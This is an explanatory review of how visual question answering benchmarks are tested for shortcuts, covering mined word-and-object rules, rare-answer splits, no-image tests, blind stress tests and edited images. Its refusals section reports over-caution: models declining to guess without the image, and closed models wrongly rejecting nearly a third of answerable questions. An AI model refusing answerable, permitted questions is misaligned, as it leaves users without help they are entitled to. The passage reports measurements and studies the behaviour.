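Within each imbalanced group, an answer is rare if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer. Suppose 100 questions ask about the colour of roses, and the answers are "red" 60 times, "white" 25 times, "yellow" 10 times and "pink" 5 times. The average is 25, so the limit is 30, and every colour except red is rare. The definition is broad, since "white" is correct a quarter of the time. If the factor were 0.3 instead of 1.2, only "pink" would be rare.

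The test set has 1,733 questions with common answers and 1,063 with rare ones:

| Model | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| UpDn | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 |
| UpDn with RUBi | 40.8 | 35.7 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin | 35.9 | 32.2 |

The two methods for reducing bias narrowed the gap between accuracy on common and rare answers only by lowering both, so a small gap does not by itself show progress. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only branch during the test, accuracy on rare answers returned to 42.1%, the same as UpDn's. Suppressing the frequent patterns had therefore not improved accuracy on rare answers.

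The broad definition also makes the models look less dependent on frequency than they are. On the larger validation set, models without access to the human object annotations scored about 30 points lower on the rarest answers than overall.

GQA-OOD groups questions without considering the image, so an object that gives away the answer can go unnoticed. Its automatically generated questions also have a limited vocabulary and artificial syntax, as Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge.

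### Rules that combine words and objects

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched for shortcuts that use the image as well as the question. They ran an object detector on the VQA v2 images and recorded the words in each training question, the detected objects and the correct answer. A program then looked for combinations that occurred in about eight or more examples. A combination of words and objects became a rule if the same answer was correct at least 30% of the time.

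One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It applied to 667 training questions and was right for 98.05% of them. On the validation set, which was not used to find the rule, it was right for 98.97% of 291 questions. The rule does not depend on word order or the racket's position, so it fails on the question about the soccer field.

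The program found about 1.12 million rules, many of them overlapping, and about 90% combine words with objects. Dancette and colleagues used them to divide the validation questions into three groups:

| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rule gives the correct answer | 147,681 | 68.9% |
| Rules apply, but all give wrong answers | 63,298 | 29.5% |
| No rule applies | 3,375 | 1.6% |

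The rules thus cover more than 98% of the questions, but a guesser could not necessarily answer 69% of them, because several rules with different answers can apply to one question and the guesser would have to know which to follow. A program that combined the rules by their reliability scored 42.26%, slightly less than the 44.12% of a question-only model.

The 63,298 questions on which every rule fails make up a test set called VQA-CE, for "counterexamples". ViLBERT, in the table below, was pretrained on captioned images before its training on VQA v2.

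| Model | All questions | VQA-CE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 44.12 | 11.59 | 32.5 |
| UpDn | 63.52 | 33.91 | 29.6 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 28.5 |
| UpDn with RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | 29.6 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin | 61.15 | 34.26 | 26.9 |
| UpDn with random-image penalty | 63.34 | 34.41 | 28.9 |

Teney and colleagues had used the random-image penalty to expose flaws in VQA-CP. It raised UpDn's accuracy by 15.6 points on that benchmark but by only 0.5 points on VQA-CE. None of the seven bias-reduction methods tested raised accuracy on VQA-CE by more than 0.5 points.

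Part of the drop is due to the mix of questions. Most yes/no questions have at least one successful rule, so VQA-CE consists largely of harder questions that begin with "what", "where" or "why". But the mix can't explain the whole drop. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, UpDn scored 44.90% on number questions, its worst answer type, which is still 11 points above its score on VQA-CE. The remaining difference could come from shortcuts, unusually difficult images or both.

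Some counterexamples also result from mistakes by the object detector, which in one case labelled a scooter as a skateboard. When Dancette and colleagues repeated the analysis with COCO's human-made object labels, UpDn scored 37.77% on the counterexamples, still almost 26 points below its overall accuracy.

### Nine kinds of shortcut

A method that works against one kind of cue may fail against another. To test this, Si, Meng and colleagues built VQA-VS (*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, 2022), which has a test set for each of nine kinds of cue. They pooled the public questions of VQA v2 and randomly split them into training (70%), validation (5%) and ordinary test (25%) sets. They then labelled each question with its opening, a keyword from the remaining words, an object in the image, and several combinations of these.

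To find the keyword, they measured how strongly each word *w* is associated with the correct answer *a*:

$$\text{MI}(w,a) = \log \frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\,f(a)/K}$$

Here $f$ counts the questions in which the word, the answer or both occur, and $K$ is the total number of questions. Suppose "grass" occurs in 1,000 of 100,000 questions and "green" is the answer to 2,000. By chance, they would occur together in 20 questions. If they occur together in 600, the ratio is 30, and "grass" is a strong candidate. The word with the highest ratio becomes the keyword, and the same calculation selects an object. Because the calculation uses the correct answer, the same question can get different keywords for two photographs.

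One of the paper's examples, a question about the material of the wall behind a bed, has the opening "what type of", the keyword "material" and the object "chair". A model relying on that combination might give the usual material of a chair instead of basing its answer on the wall.

Si and colleagues grouped the ordinary test questions by each kind of cue and selected the rare answers the way GQA-OOD does. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on seven of the nine resulting sets and the change, in points, with each of three alternatives. One of the two versions of Learned-Mixin tries to correct for the question's opening, and the other for the whole question.

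| Test set based on | UpDn | Learned-Mixin, opening | Learned-Mixin, whole question | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 32.43 | +0.93 | −1.01 | +4.03 |
| Keyword | 45.10 | −1.13 | +0.13 | +6.85 |
| Opening and keyword | 55.29 | −2.06 | +0.81 | +7.93 |
| Object | 33.39 | +0.33 | −1.20 | +4.30 |
| Two objects | 41.31 | +0.08 | −1.35 | +5.09 |
| Keyword and object | 54.29 | −3.15 | +0.10 | +8.17 |
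| Opening, keyword and object | 56.92 | −1.95 | +0.45 | +10.52 |
| Ordinary test set | 65.20 | −8.31 | −1.19 | +7.01 |

Methods that helped with one kind of cue generally didn't help with the others. Correcting for the question's opening improved accuracy on three of the nine sets, and correcting for the whole question improved it on five others. All the gains were below one point. A third version, which tried to correct for the image, lowered accuracy on all nine sets.

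The gain on the "object" set doesn't show that correcting for the opening also works against image cues. About 79% of the questions in the "opening" set are also in the "object" set, so the two results are far from independent. The objects are also limited to the roughly 80 kinds that COCO labels.

LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, did better on every set. Si and colleagues attribute this to its better representation of images and language. But its average on the nine sets was 18.5 points below its score on the ordinary test set, almost the same gap as UpDn's 18.4, so it was not noticeably less affected by rare answers.

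### What each test can detect

| Test | What a poor result can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Partial and reordered questions (Peng and colleagues) | Dependence on certain words or their order | Cues in the image |
| GQA-OOD | Difficulty with answers that are rare for a question's subject | Cues in the image, and problems specific to natural wording |
| VQA-CE | Difficulty when simple combinations of words and objects mislead | Which cue a model used, and cues such as an object's position |
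| VQA-VS | Differences between kinds of cue | Objects without a COCO label, and effects hidden by overlap between the sets |

VQA-CE and VQA-VS are the most useful of these for studying cues that combine the question and the image. GQA-OOD is better for checking whether a model follows the usual answer for a particular subject. Only VQA-CE starts from rules that researchers can read, which makes it easier to find examples to inspect.

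### Whether models use the rules

Finding a rule in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Someone who understands tennis would also answer "tennis" to most of the questions covered by the racket rule. Low accuracy on the exceptions isn't proof either, since those questions may be harder.

Dancette and colleagues compared each rule's answers with those of trained models, including on questions where the rule is wrong. One rule answers "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the image contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. It applied to 55 validation questions and was wrong on about seven. UpDn and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time, but the question-only model did so only 23.6% of the time.

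This is fairly good evidence for that rule but much weaker for most of the others. The paper lists 11 rules with complete agreement, chosen from more than a million because they matched the models so well. Judging by the published percentages, they cover about 142 validation questions and fail on only about 25. A model could also make the same mistake for another reason, such as by confusing a scooter with a skateboard just as the detector did. The comparison doesn't show how much of a model's total accuracy depends on such rules.

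Experiments that change the training data provide stronger evidence that models learn answer frequencies. Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on a balanced and an unbalanced version of GQA. Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.7% and 59.8%, but accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% with balanced training and 18.3% without it. Si and colleagues varied the share of training examples with common answers while keeping the total constant. As that share rose, accuracy on rare answers fell substantially, while accuracy on common answers improved little once the share passed about 30%. These experiments don't show which rule a model used to reach an answer. Removing the racket from an image and asking about the soccer field again would test that more directly.

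### Tests of newer models

The scores of UpDn, LXMERT and ViLBERT are now of mainly historical interest. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, ran both VQA-CE and GQA-OOD on PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model. They tested it before and after further training on VQA v2 or GQA:

| PaliGemma-3B | VQA v2 | VQA-CE | GQA | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 54.42 | 30.68 | 41.44 | 29.33 |
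| After further training | 86.29 | 71.73 | 67.00 | 53.97 |

After training on VQA v2, PaliGemma scored more than twice as high on VQA-CE as UpDn, and its score dropped about half as much from the full validation set to VQA-CE. Before this training, PaliGemma's drop was larger, at almost 24 points. It could not yet have learned the mined rules from VQA v2, so much of that drop probably reflects harder questions, or associations such as rackets with tennis that also occur in other data. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues report a single GQA-OOD score rather than separate scores for common and rare answers, so the result is less informative about priors.

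*TopoPerception* (2025) gives a reason why rules mined from training data may matter less for current models. It distinguishes shortcuts based on things that often occur together from those that follow from the meaning of a single example, such as a question that contains its own answer. Researchers usually test large vision-language models without first training them on the benchmark, so the paper considers them mainly vulnerable to the second kind. This view is reasonable for a new benchmark, but less so for VQA v2, whose questions have long been available as training data.

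Knowledge from earlier training can provide a shortcut. *Chimera* (2025) found that vision-language models sometimes answered questions about diagrams from remembered facts or from patterns in the wording and answer options. These effects tended to be stronger in larger models. *GridVQA-X* (2026) generates its own data to separate shortcuts based on keywords from those based on the background.

Images can also reveal answers by accident. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether models recognise unanswerable questions. Simple classifiers received either the question or the image and predicted whether the question was answerable. Their scores are AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random unanswerable example above a random answerable one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On one set of questions about tables, a classifier given only the image scored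 100%, because the method used to hide information had left visible traces. On another benchmark's questions with missing answer options, a classifier given only the text scored 100%. Testing only the text or only the image would have missed one of these flaws, and testing each separately could still miss a cue that requires both.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) tests eight vision-language models, including some from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and uses VQA-CE and GQA-OOD as comparisons for its own method. That method adds unusual but plausible details to image captions and generates new pictures from the edited captions. For example, it might give a cow a crown, which doesn't change the answer to "which animal". An object detector checks that the answer is still visible, and the method keeps the picture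 on which a weaker model does worst.

Accuracy fell by about 23% on these pictures, which were harder for the models than most older VQA tests. Some of the drop may come from faulty pictures. People checked 699 generated images and found that about one in six of those the detector had accepted didn't contain the required object. Choosing the pictures that cause the most errors could make such faults more common in the final test.

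## Testing current models with the image removed

The question-only models of 2015 learned to guess from the benchmark's training questions. Researchers usually test current vision-language models without first training them on the benchmark, so a model may never have learned that "tennis" is the usual answer to "what sport" in a particular dataset. Its guesses may instead come from general knowledge about the world, clues in the wording or answer options, or benchmark questions and answers that leaked into its training data.

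To find out how much a model can guess, researchers run a no-image test. They give the trained model the same questions without the images and score the answers as usual.

### What to compare the score with

How much a blind model's score of 40% means depends on how the answers are distributed. The simplest comparison is with chance, which is 25% when every question has four options, but chance can be too low a baseline. *TopoPerception* asks the same question about every image, with the same five options, so a model can't tell from the text which option is right. Only three of the options are ever correct, and they are equally common. Choosing among all five at random would score 20%, but always choosing the same one of the three would score 33.3%. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 that were given the images scored between 12% and 33.3% on the easiest level, no better than always choosing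 one of those three options.

The second comparison is with the score from always giving the most frequent answer, because a model without an image may give the same answer to every question of a certain kind. On multiple-choice questions, it may always choose the same position, which raises its score if the correct option is usually there.

A third comparison uses a language model that has never been trained on images. If it does about as well as a vision-language model tested without the image, many answers must be guessable from the questions alone. The language model's score also doesn't depend on how a vision-language model behaves when its usual input is missing.

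Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, used random choice and text-only models as controls for three benchmarks of questions about videos. None of the models in the table received the videos or their subtitles, and GPT-OSS-120B can only process text:

| Answers from | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
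| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B, without the videos, scored higher on VideoMME than two older vision-language models that had them, though those models scored only about 40%. Newer models tend to guess better, so a benchmark can become easier to answer without visual input even if its questions stay the same. Reports of no-image results should therefore include the model's name and the date.

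Zhang, Hwang and colleagues count every question that a model answers correctly without the video as answerable from text. That overstates the problem, because some of those answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its blind accuracy *a* is

$$a = k + (1-k)\,c \qquad\text{and so}\qquad k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Here *c* is the chance level. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on VideoMME, *k* is (58.2 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 44%, so luck accounts for the other 14 points of its score. The same calculation gives about 57% for VideoMMMU and 54% for MMVU. These are rough estimates, because a model that can rule out two of four options doesn't know the answer but guesses better than chance. They are still high for benchmarks meant to measure video understanding.

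Repeating a question can reduce or increase the effect of lucky guesses, depending on how the answers are scored. When Zhang, Hwang and colleagues checked a collection of training questions, they gave a model some multiple-choice questions twice, with the options in a different order, and counted a question as answerable only if the model was right both times. With four options, random guesses would pass this check about 6% of the time. In another analysis, they asked a small model each question ten times and found that at least one answer was correct for 74.5% of the video questions. Guessing alone could produce a rate this high, since ten random guesses on a four-option question include the correct answer 94% of the time.

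### How a question gives away its answer

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues describe four ways models arrive at the right answer without the video. One is to use a hint in the wording. For example, a question asks how a cookie changes after being decorated, and the correct option is that it becomes more colourful. Another way is to use general knowledge. For example, a question asks what a person relies on while descending a cliff, and the answer is a rope.

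A model can also eliminate options that make no sense, as when a question asks where someone is pouring cooking oil and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. Or it may guess based on a typical scene and happen to be right, such as answering that a cat is grooming itself. These examples come from the collection of training questions, but VideoMME also has questions of all four kinds.

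None of these questions has a very predictable answer in the way that questions in the older datasets did. "Into the wok" is presumably a rare answer in the collection and would be hard to guess without the options. A table of common answers for each question opening would miss it. This is one reason a per-type prior baseline, which was useful for the 2015 dataset, is not enough for a benchmark with answer options.

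### AI2D, MMMU and other image benchmarks

Similar problems affect benchmarks with still images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examined 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks. They gave only the text of each question to five models from different companies, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected eight answers from each model. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions from many subjects.

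The MMMU figure is close to a separate result by Brown and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of 847 multiple-choice MMMU questions correctly without the images. This agreement makes it less likely that either figure is due to an unusual model or prompt.

Yuan and colleagues then removed yes/no questions if the average accuracy without the image was above 80%, and other questions if it was above 50%. This eliminated 9,465 questions, or 40.7% of the total. They also removed questions that nearly every model answered correctly with the image, as well as faulty questions, which left 7,262. The final collection, MMGist, keeps 96% of the questions from ZeroBench, a benchmark of very hard visual puzzles, but only 15.7% of those from MMMU.

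Some questions that pass the filters can still be guessed. A four-option question that models answer correctly 45% of the time without the image stays in, although chance is 25%. Filtering can also create a new prior. Suppose all five models tend to answer "yes" when they have no image. The questions they get right will mostly be ones whose answer is "yes". The filter then removes mostly those questions, and a guesser can do well on the rest by answering "no". Yuan and colleagues don't report that this happened, but it would be easy to check by counting the remaining answers.

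The models' order barely changed. Across 27 models, the ranking on MMGist had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking on all 23,250 questions, where 1 would mean the same order. Questions that models can answer without the image may therefore inflate scores a great deal but have little effect on the ranking. This inflation matters less to people who only want to compare models than to those who want to know how well a model can see.

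### Training a blind model on the test questions

A no-image test measures what a model can already guess. It doesn't measure how much better the model could guess if it learned the benchmark's patterns, as the question-only models of 2015 did. Many current benchmarks have no training set from which to learn them, so Brown and colleagues use the test set itself. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, works like this:

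1. They divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. They train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts, without any images.
3. They test it on the fifth part.
4. They repeat this with a fresh copy of the model until each part has served as the test once.

This is a standard technique called cross-validation. Every question gets a score from a model that hasn't trained on it, so the model can benefit only from patterns that recur across questions, not from memorising individual answers.

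The score for a single question is its bias score, *s(x)*. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability that the blind model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct number. Brown and colleagues compare the bias score with the score of the same model before training, which they call zero-shot:

$$\Delta s(x) = s(x) - s_{\text{zero-shot}}(x)$$

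CV-Bench, which is built largely from question templates, has questions about which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that mention them. Suppose a question asks about a book and a bookcase, and the untrained model gives "book" a probability of 50%. After training on the other parts of the test, it might give "book" 95%. If "book" is correct, *s(x)* is 0.95 and Δ*s(x)* is 0.45. A high *s(x)* means that the question is easy to answer without the image, and a high Δ*s(x)* means that the model learned to do so from the rest of the test.

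Averaged over all the questions, the results differ widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o, in the last column, had no training on the test questions, and its scores are ordinary accuracy, so they are only roughly comparable with the others:

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | Gain | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | not given |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
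| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not given |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor spaces, is hard to answer blind at first, but its questions follow templates and a model can learn the patterns in their answers. MMMU has few such patterns, yet GPT-4o answers over half of its questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mainly to what GPT-4o learned in training. They also found that using a larger language model raises blind scores on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench, as one would expect if knowledge matters much more on MMMU.

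MMStar serves as a control because it excludes questions that language models could answer without the image. An untrained model scores about 25% on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so the two would appear equally resistant to guessing in an ordinary no-image test. Training raises the score by 5.4 points on MMStar but by 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions.

The exact gains are less certain than the general pattern. On CV-Bench, when the untrained model failed to name an option, as it often did, Brown and colleagues gave it credit for a random guess. Counting those responses as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points. Training on some questions about a room could also help the model answer others about the same room. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same part of the data, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only slightly, to 17.0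 points.

A stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, so a small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark has no such patterns. The method also can't find shortcuts that depend on the image, such as answering "tennis" whenever the image shows a racket.

The result is relevant to real scores because a model can learn the same patterns legitimately, without training on test answers. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 questions about other rooms and trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model, on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the 20.4-point gain would probably conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

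### The pruned VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues also made a smaller version of VSI-Bench, called VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote a separate filter for each type of question, based on how predictable the answers were. For questions about an object's size, for instance, they looked at how close the object was to the average size of its kind. Dishwashers are nearly all the same size, so asking for a dishwasher's size reveals little about whether a model can see it. In all, the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

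| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original, with video | Original, without | Pruned, with video | Pruned, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After the extra training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |

The gap between the trained model's scores with and without the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. The filters were designed to remove predictable questions, so a drop in the blind score was expected. The wider gap is better evidence, because removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 points on average. The effect was large for only two of the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested, and both had high blind scores on the original.

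Pruning removed 85.7% of one kind of question about directions but only 2.3% of an easier kind, so the pruned version's total score measures a different mix of abilities. Pruning may also have introduced new priors. If the filters remove objects of typical size, a model could learn that the typical size is usually wrong, much as models could score well on VQA-CP by avoiding the common training answers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create such patterns. They didn't repeat the stress test on the pruned version, which they release as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement.

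Pruning can also fail to help when models can answer a benchmark's questions from knowledge, without the image. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 MMMU questions with the highest Δ*s(x)*, and the difference between one model's scores with and without the image rose only from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Removing 100 questions at random could easily have had the same effect.

### Using the no-image test to choose training data

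Zhang, Hwang and colleagues used a no-image test to filter training data rather than a benchmark. They started with 263,071 questions about images and videos and removed the 30.9% that GPT-5 Mini answered correctly from the text alone. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on the full and filtered sets. With 16 frames from each video, its average score on the three video benchmarks was 54.6% before training, 52.0% after training on the full set, and 56.8% after training on the filtered set.

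This suggests that training a model on questions it can answer without the video may lead it to pay less attention to the video. The evidence would be stronger with a third training set, randomly cut to the same size. Without it, it is unclear how much of the gain depended on which questions were removed.

The choice of filtering model also matters, because a question that one model can't answer without the image may still be easy for another. GPT-5 Mini failed on 69.1% of the training questions without the images or videos, but only 55.3% were missed by all three models that Zhang, Hwang and colleagues tried.

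### GPT-4o on DocVQA without the page

DocVQA should be a difficult benchmark to answer blind. It has no answer options, and always giving the most common training answer scores less than 1%. Yet Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Document Haystacks*, report that GPT-4o answered 26.4% of the DocVQA questions they tested without seeing the page. They also tested two open models, and used a second dataset, InfographicVQA, which asks about infographics:

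| Model, without the image | DocVQA | InfographicVQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 54.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.7% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4% | 11.3% |

Chen and colleagues were building a benchmark in which a system has to find the right page among up to 1,000 documents, so they wanted to remove questions that didn't need a page. They gave each model the question followed by "answer briefly", then used another language model to check whether the reply matched the accepted answer. This check may accept replies that DocVQA's usual scoring would reject.

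The paper also doesn't state how many questions the 26.4% is based on or which part of DocVQA they came from. Two earlier steps in the process removed general questions such as "What is the table number?", which could apply to many pages. If Chen and colleagues ran the no-image test after those steps, the remaining questions would mostly mention particular people, titles or events, which give a model more clues to the answer. The figure for DocVQA as a whole could then be considerably lower.

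There are at least three possible explanations for GPT-4o's result:

- **Guessable answers.** Some questions ask for a small number or a choice between two things. But this would help the open models too, as would a generous judge, and they scored less than 5%. These factors probably explain only a few of GPT-4o's 26.4 points, unless it is a much better guesser.
- **General knowledge.** This is the explanation that Chen and colleagues give. It fits InfographicVQA well, since infographics often present public facts. One of their examples asks how many sports there were at the 2008 Paralympics in Beijing. It fits DocVQA less well, because many of its questions are about dates and amounts in old letters and company records.
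- **Leakage.** DocVQA has been public since 2020, so GPT-4o may have seen questions and answers from it in training. Chen and colleagues didn't test for this. Borchmann's tests of text-only GPT-4 models gave a hint of leakage, but only a weak one.

Knowledge is probably the main explanation for InfographicVQA. For DocVQA, leakage seems at least as likely, though the published figures aren't enough to tell. A better test would use new questions about pages from the same archive that aren't in DocVQA. If GPT-4o still scored about as well without seeing the pages, knowledge would be the better explanation. If its score fell to the level of the open models, leakage would be the better explanation.

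Whatever the cause, the result is consistent with the earlier evidence that DocVQA's answers vary widely. A question can have an answer that occurs nowhere else in the dataset and still be easy for a model whose training data included the answer.

### A benchmark on which little can be guessed

On some sets of questions, models lose nearly all their accuracy without the image. Singla and colleagues took 540 images and their questions from 21 existing benchmarks, including DocVQA, TextVQA and AI2D. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions about each image. It based three on the original question or on smaller questions about details of the image, and wrote the fourth from the image alone. Since the images stay the same, any difference in accuracy between the versions must come from the questions.

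Six open models answered between 40% and 69% of the original questions correctly with the image, but only 5% to 9% without it. The scores without the image seem hard to reconcile with the 66.7% that Yuan and colleagues found for AI2D alone, though part of the reason must be that most of the 21 benchmarks are harder to guess than AI2D. They are also well below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so either most of the questions were open-ended or the models often declined to answer.

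Even with the image, all 11 models in the study did worse on the new questions. Phi-4 Multimodal's accuracy fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0% on those written from the image alone, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 69.3% to 42.0%. Singla and colleagues see this as a first sign that the new questions resist guessing from the text. But the open models could answer at most 9% of the original questions without the image, so losing those answers would explain only a small part of a drop of 27 or 40 points. Most of the drop is more likely due to the new questions being harder to answer from the image.

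Human reviewers also corrected 42.8% of the answers to the new questions that Gemini wrote from the image alone. A question that can't be guessed without the image is still of little use if its accepted answer is wrong, so checking the answers is as important as the no-image test.

Singla and colleagues conclude that their questions can't be answered from the text. Their results support this for the six open models they tested without images, the largest of which has 11 billion parameters, but they didn't run that test on Claude, Gemini, GPT-5 mini or the largest Qwen model. On DocVQA without the page, GPT-4o scored more than five times as high as either open model, so low no-image scores from small models don't guarantee low scores from large ones.

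### Refusals and prompts

A model may also score badly without an image because it refuses to guess. VideoMME reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored less than 15% without the video, and cited this as evidence that its questions required the video. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to choose the most plausible option and not to refuse, and it scored 41.4%.

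VideoMME has four options for each question, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%. The original figure was far below that, which usually means that the model isn't answering or that the scoring software can't read its answers.

Refusals also affected GPT-4o's score when Brown and colleagues tested it without images. They counted a reply as wrong if it didn't name an option, and most of those replies were refusals. The model's 52.3% on MMMU is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how well it could guess.

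How often models decline to answer depends heavily on what the prompt asks. *From Knowing to Abstaining* tested this with images that were present but lacked the information needed to answer the question. When asked the question directly, open models declined only 11.4% of the time and closed models 16.3%. When asked whether the question was answerable, open models correctly said no 78.0% of the time and closed models 94.9%. But both groups also became too cautious, and the closed models wrongly rejected nearly a third of the answerable questions.

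The right prompt for a no-image test depends on the test's purpose. If researchers want to know whether a benchmark's questions give away their answers, they should tell the model to guess, since a refusal hides what it could have guessed. An ordinary prompt is better for testing how a model would behave if a user forgot to attach a picture, and a refusal is then the best answer. In either case, it helps to report the rates of refusals and wrong answers separately.

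### Whether a blind answer means the model didn't look

The most important objection to no-image tests is that a model may use the image even when it doesn't need to. A person who knows that stop signs are red could still answer a question about a stop sign's colour by looking at the sign. If a model answers a question correctly both with and without the image, nobody can tell from its answers whether it used the image when it had one.

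Subtracting the blind score from the full score gives only a minimum for how often a model used the image to answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly with the images and 50% without them. It must get at least 20% of the questions right only with the image, but it might have used the image for all 70%. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues go too far when they attribute most of the models' benchmark performance to language priors and not to understanding the videos. Their results show only that the models could have earned much of their score without the videos.

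This objection is a better defense of the model than of the benchmark. If a model can answer a question without the image, a correct answer is poor evidence that it can see, even if it used the image. On a benchmark of such questions, a model with excellent vision and one with none would get similar scores.

A model that answers correctly only with the image must be using the image in some way, but not necessarily in the right way. For example, it might recognise a racket and guess "tennis". Testing whether a model bases its answer on the relevant part of an image requires changing what the image shows.

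### Images that contradict the usual answer

A picture of a rabbit edited to have four ears can show whether someone looked or guessed, which removing the picture can't. Someone asked how many ears a rabbit has will say two without looking. That is also the correct answer for an ordinary picture, so it doesn't show whether the person looked. Only someone who relies on the edited picture will say four.

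The two tests work best together. These are the likely explanations for some patterns of answers to the question about the rabbit's ears:

| Without a picture | Ordinary picture | Picture with four ears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | Four | The model knows the usual answer but gives priority to the picture |
| Two | Two | Two | The model follows the usual answer or doesn't notice the extra ears |
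| Refuses | Two | Two | The model may recognise the rabbit and then answer from memory |
| Refuses | Two | Three | The model probably tries to count but makes a mistake |

The third pattern shows why a no-image test isn't enough. If a question asks how many ears "the animal" has, without saying it is a rabbit, a model without the image has little basis for an answer. A benchmark of such questions could easily pass a no-image test. But a model could do well on the ordinary pictures by recognising the animal and recalling how many ears it normally has, as the models tested by Alzahrani and colleagues apparently did.

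Recent models still fail many of these tests, as Claude Sonnet 5 did on the edited pictures in the same experiments. A no-image test would not have revealed this, because it can identify questions that are easy to guess but can't show whether a model will stop guessing when the picture shows something else.

Tests with contradictory images have their own weaknesses. Unusual pictures may be harder to read, so researchers need to check that people can answer the questions, as Alzahrani and colleagues did. They also need to look at which wrong answers a model gives. These should vary if the model misread the picture, but most should be the usual answer if it relied on learned associations. A model that fails on a rabbit with four ears may still do well on ordinary photographs, where the usual answer is nearly always right, so the test is most informative for uses in which exceptions matter,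 such as checking a product for a missing part.
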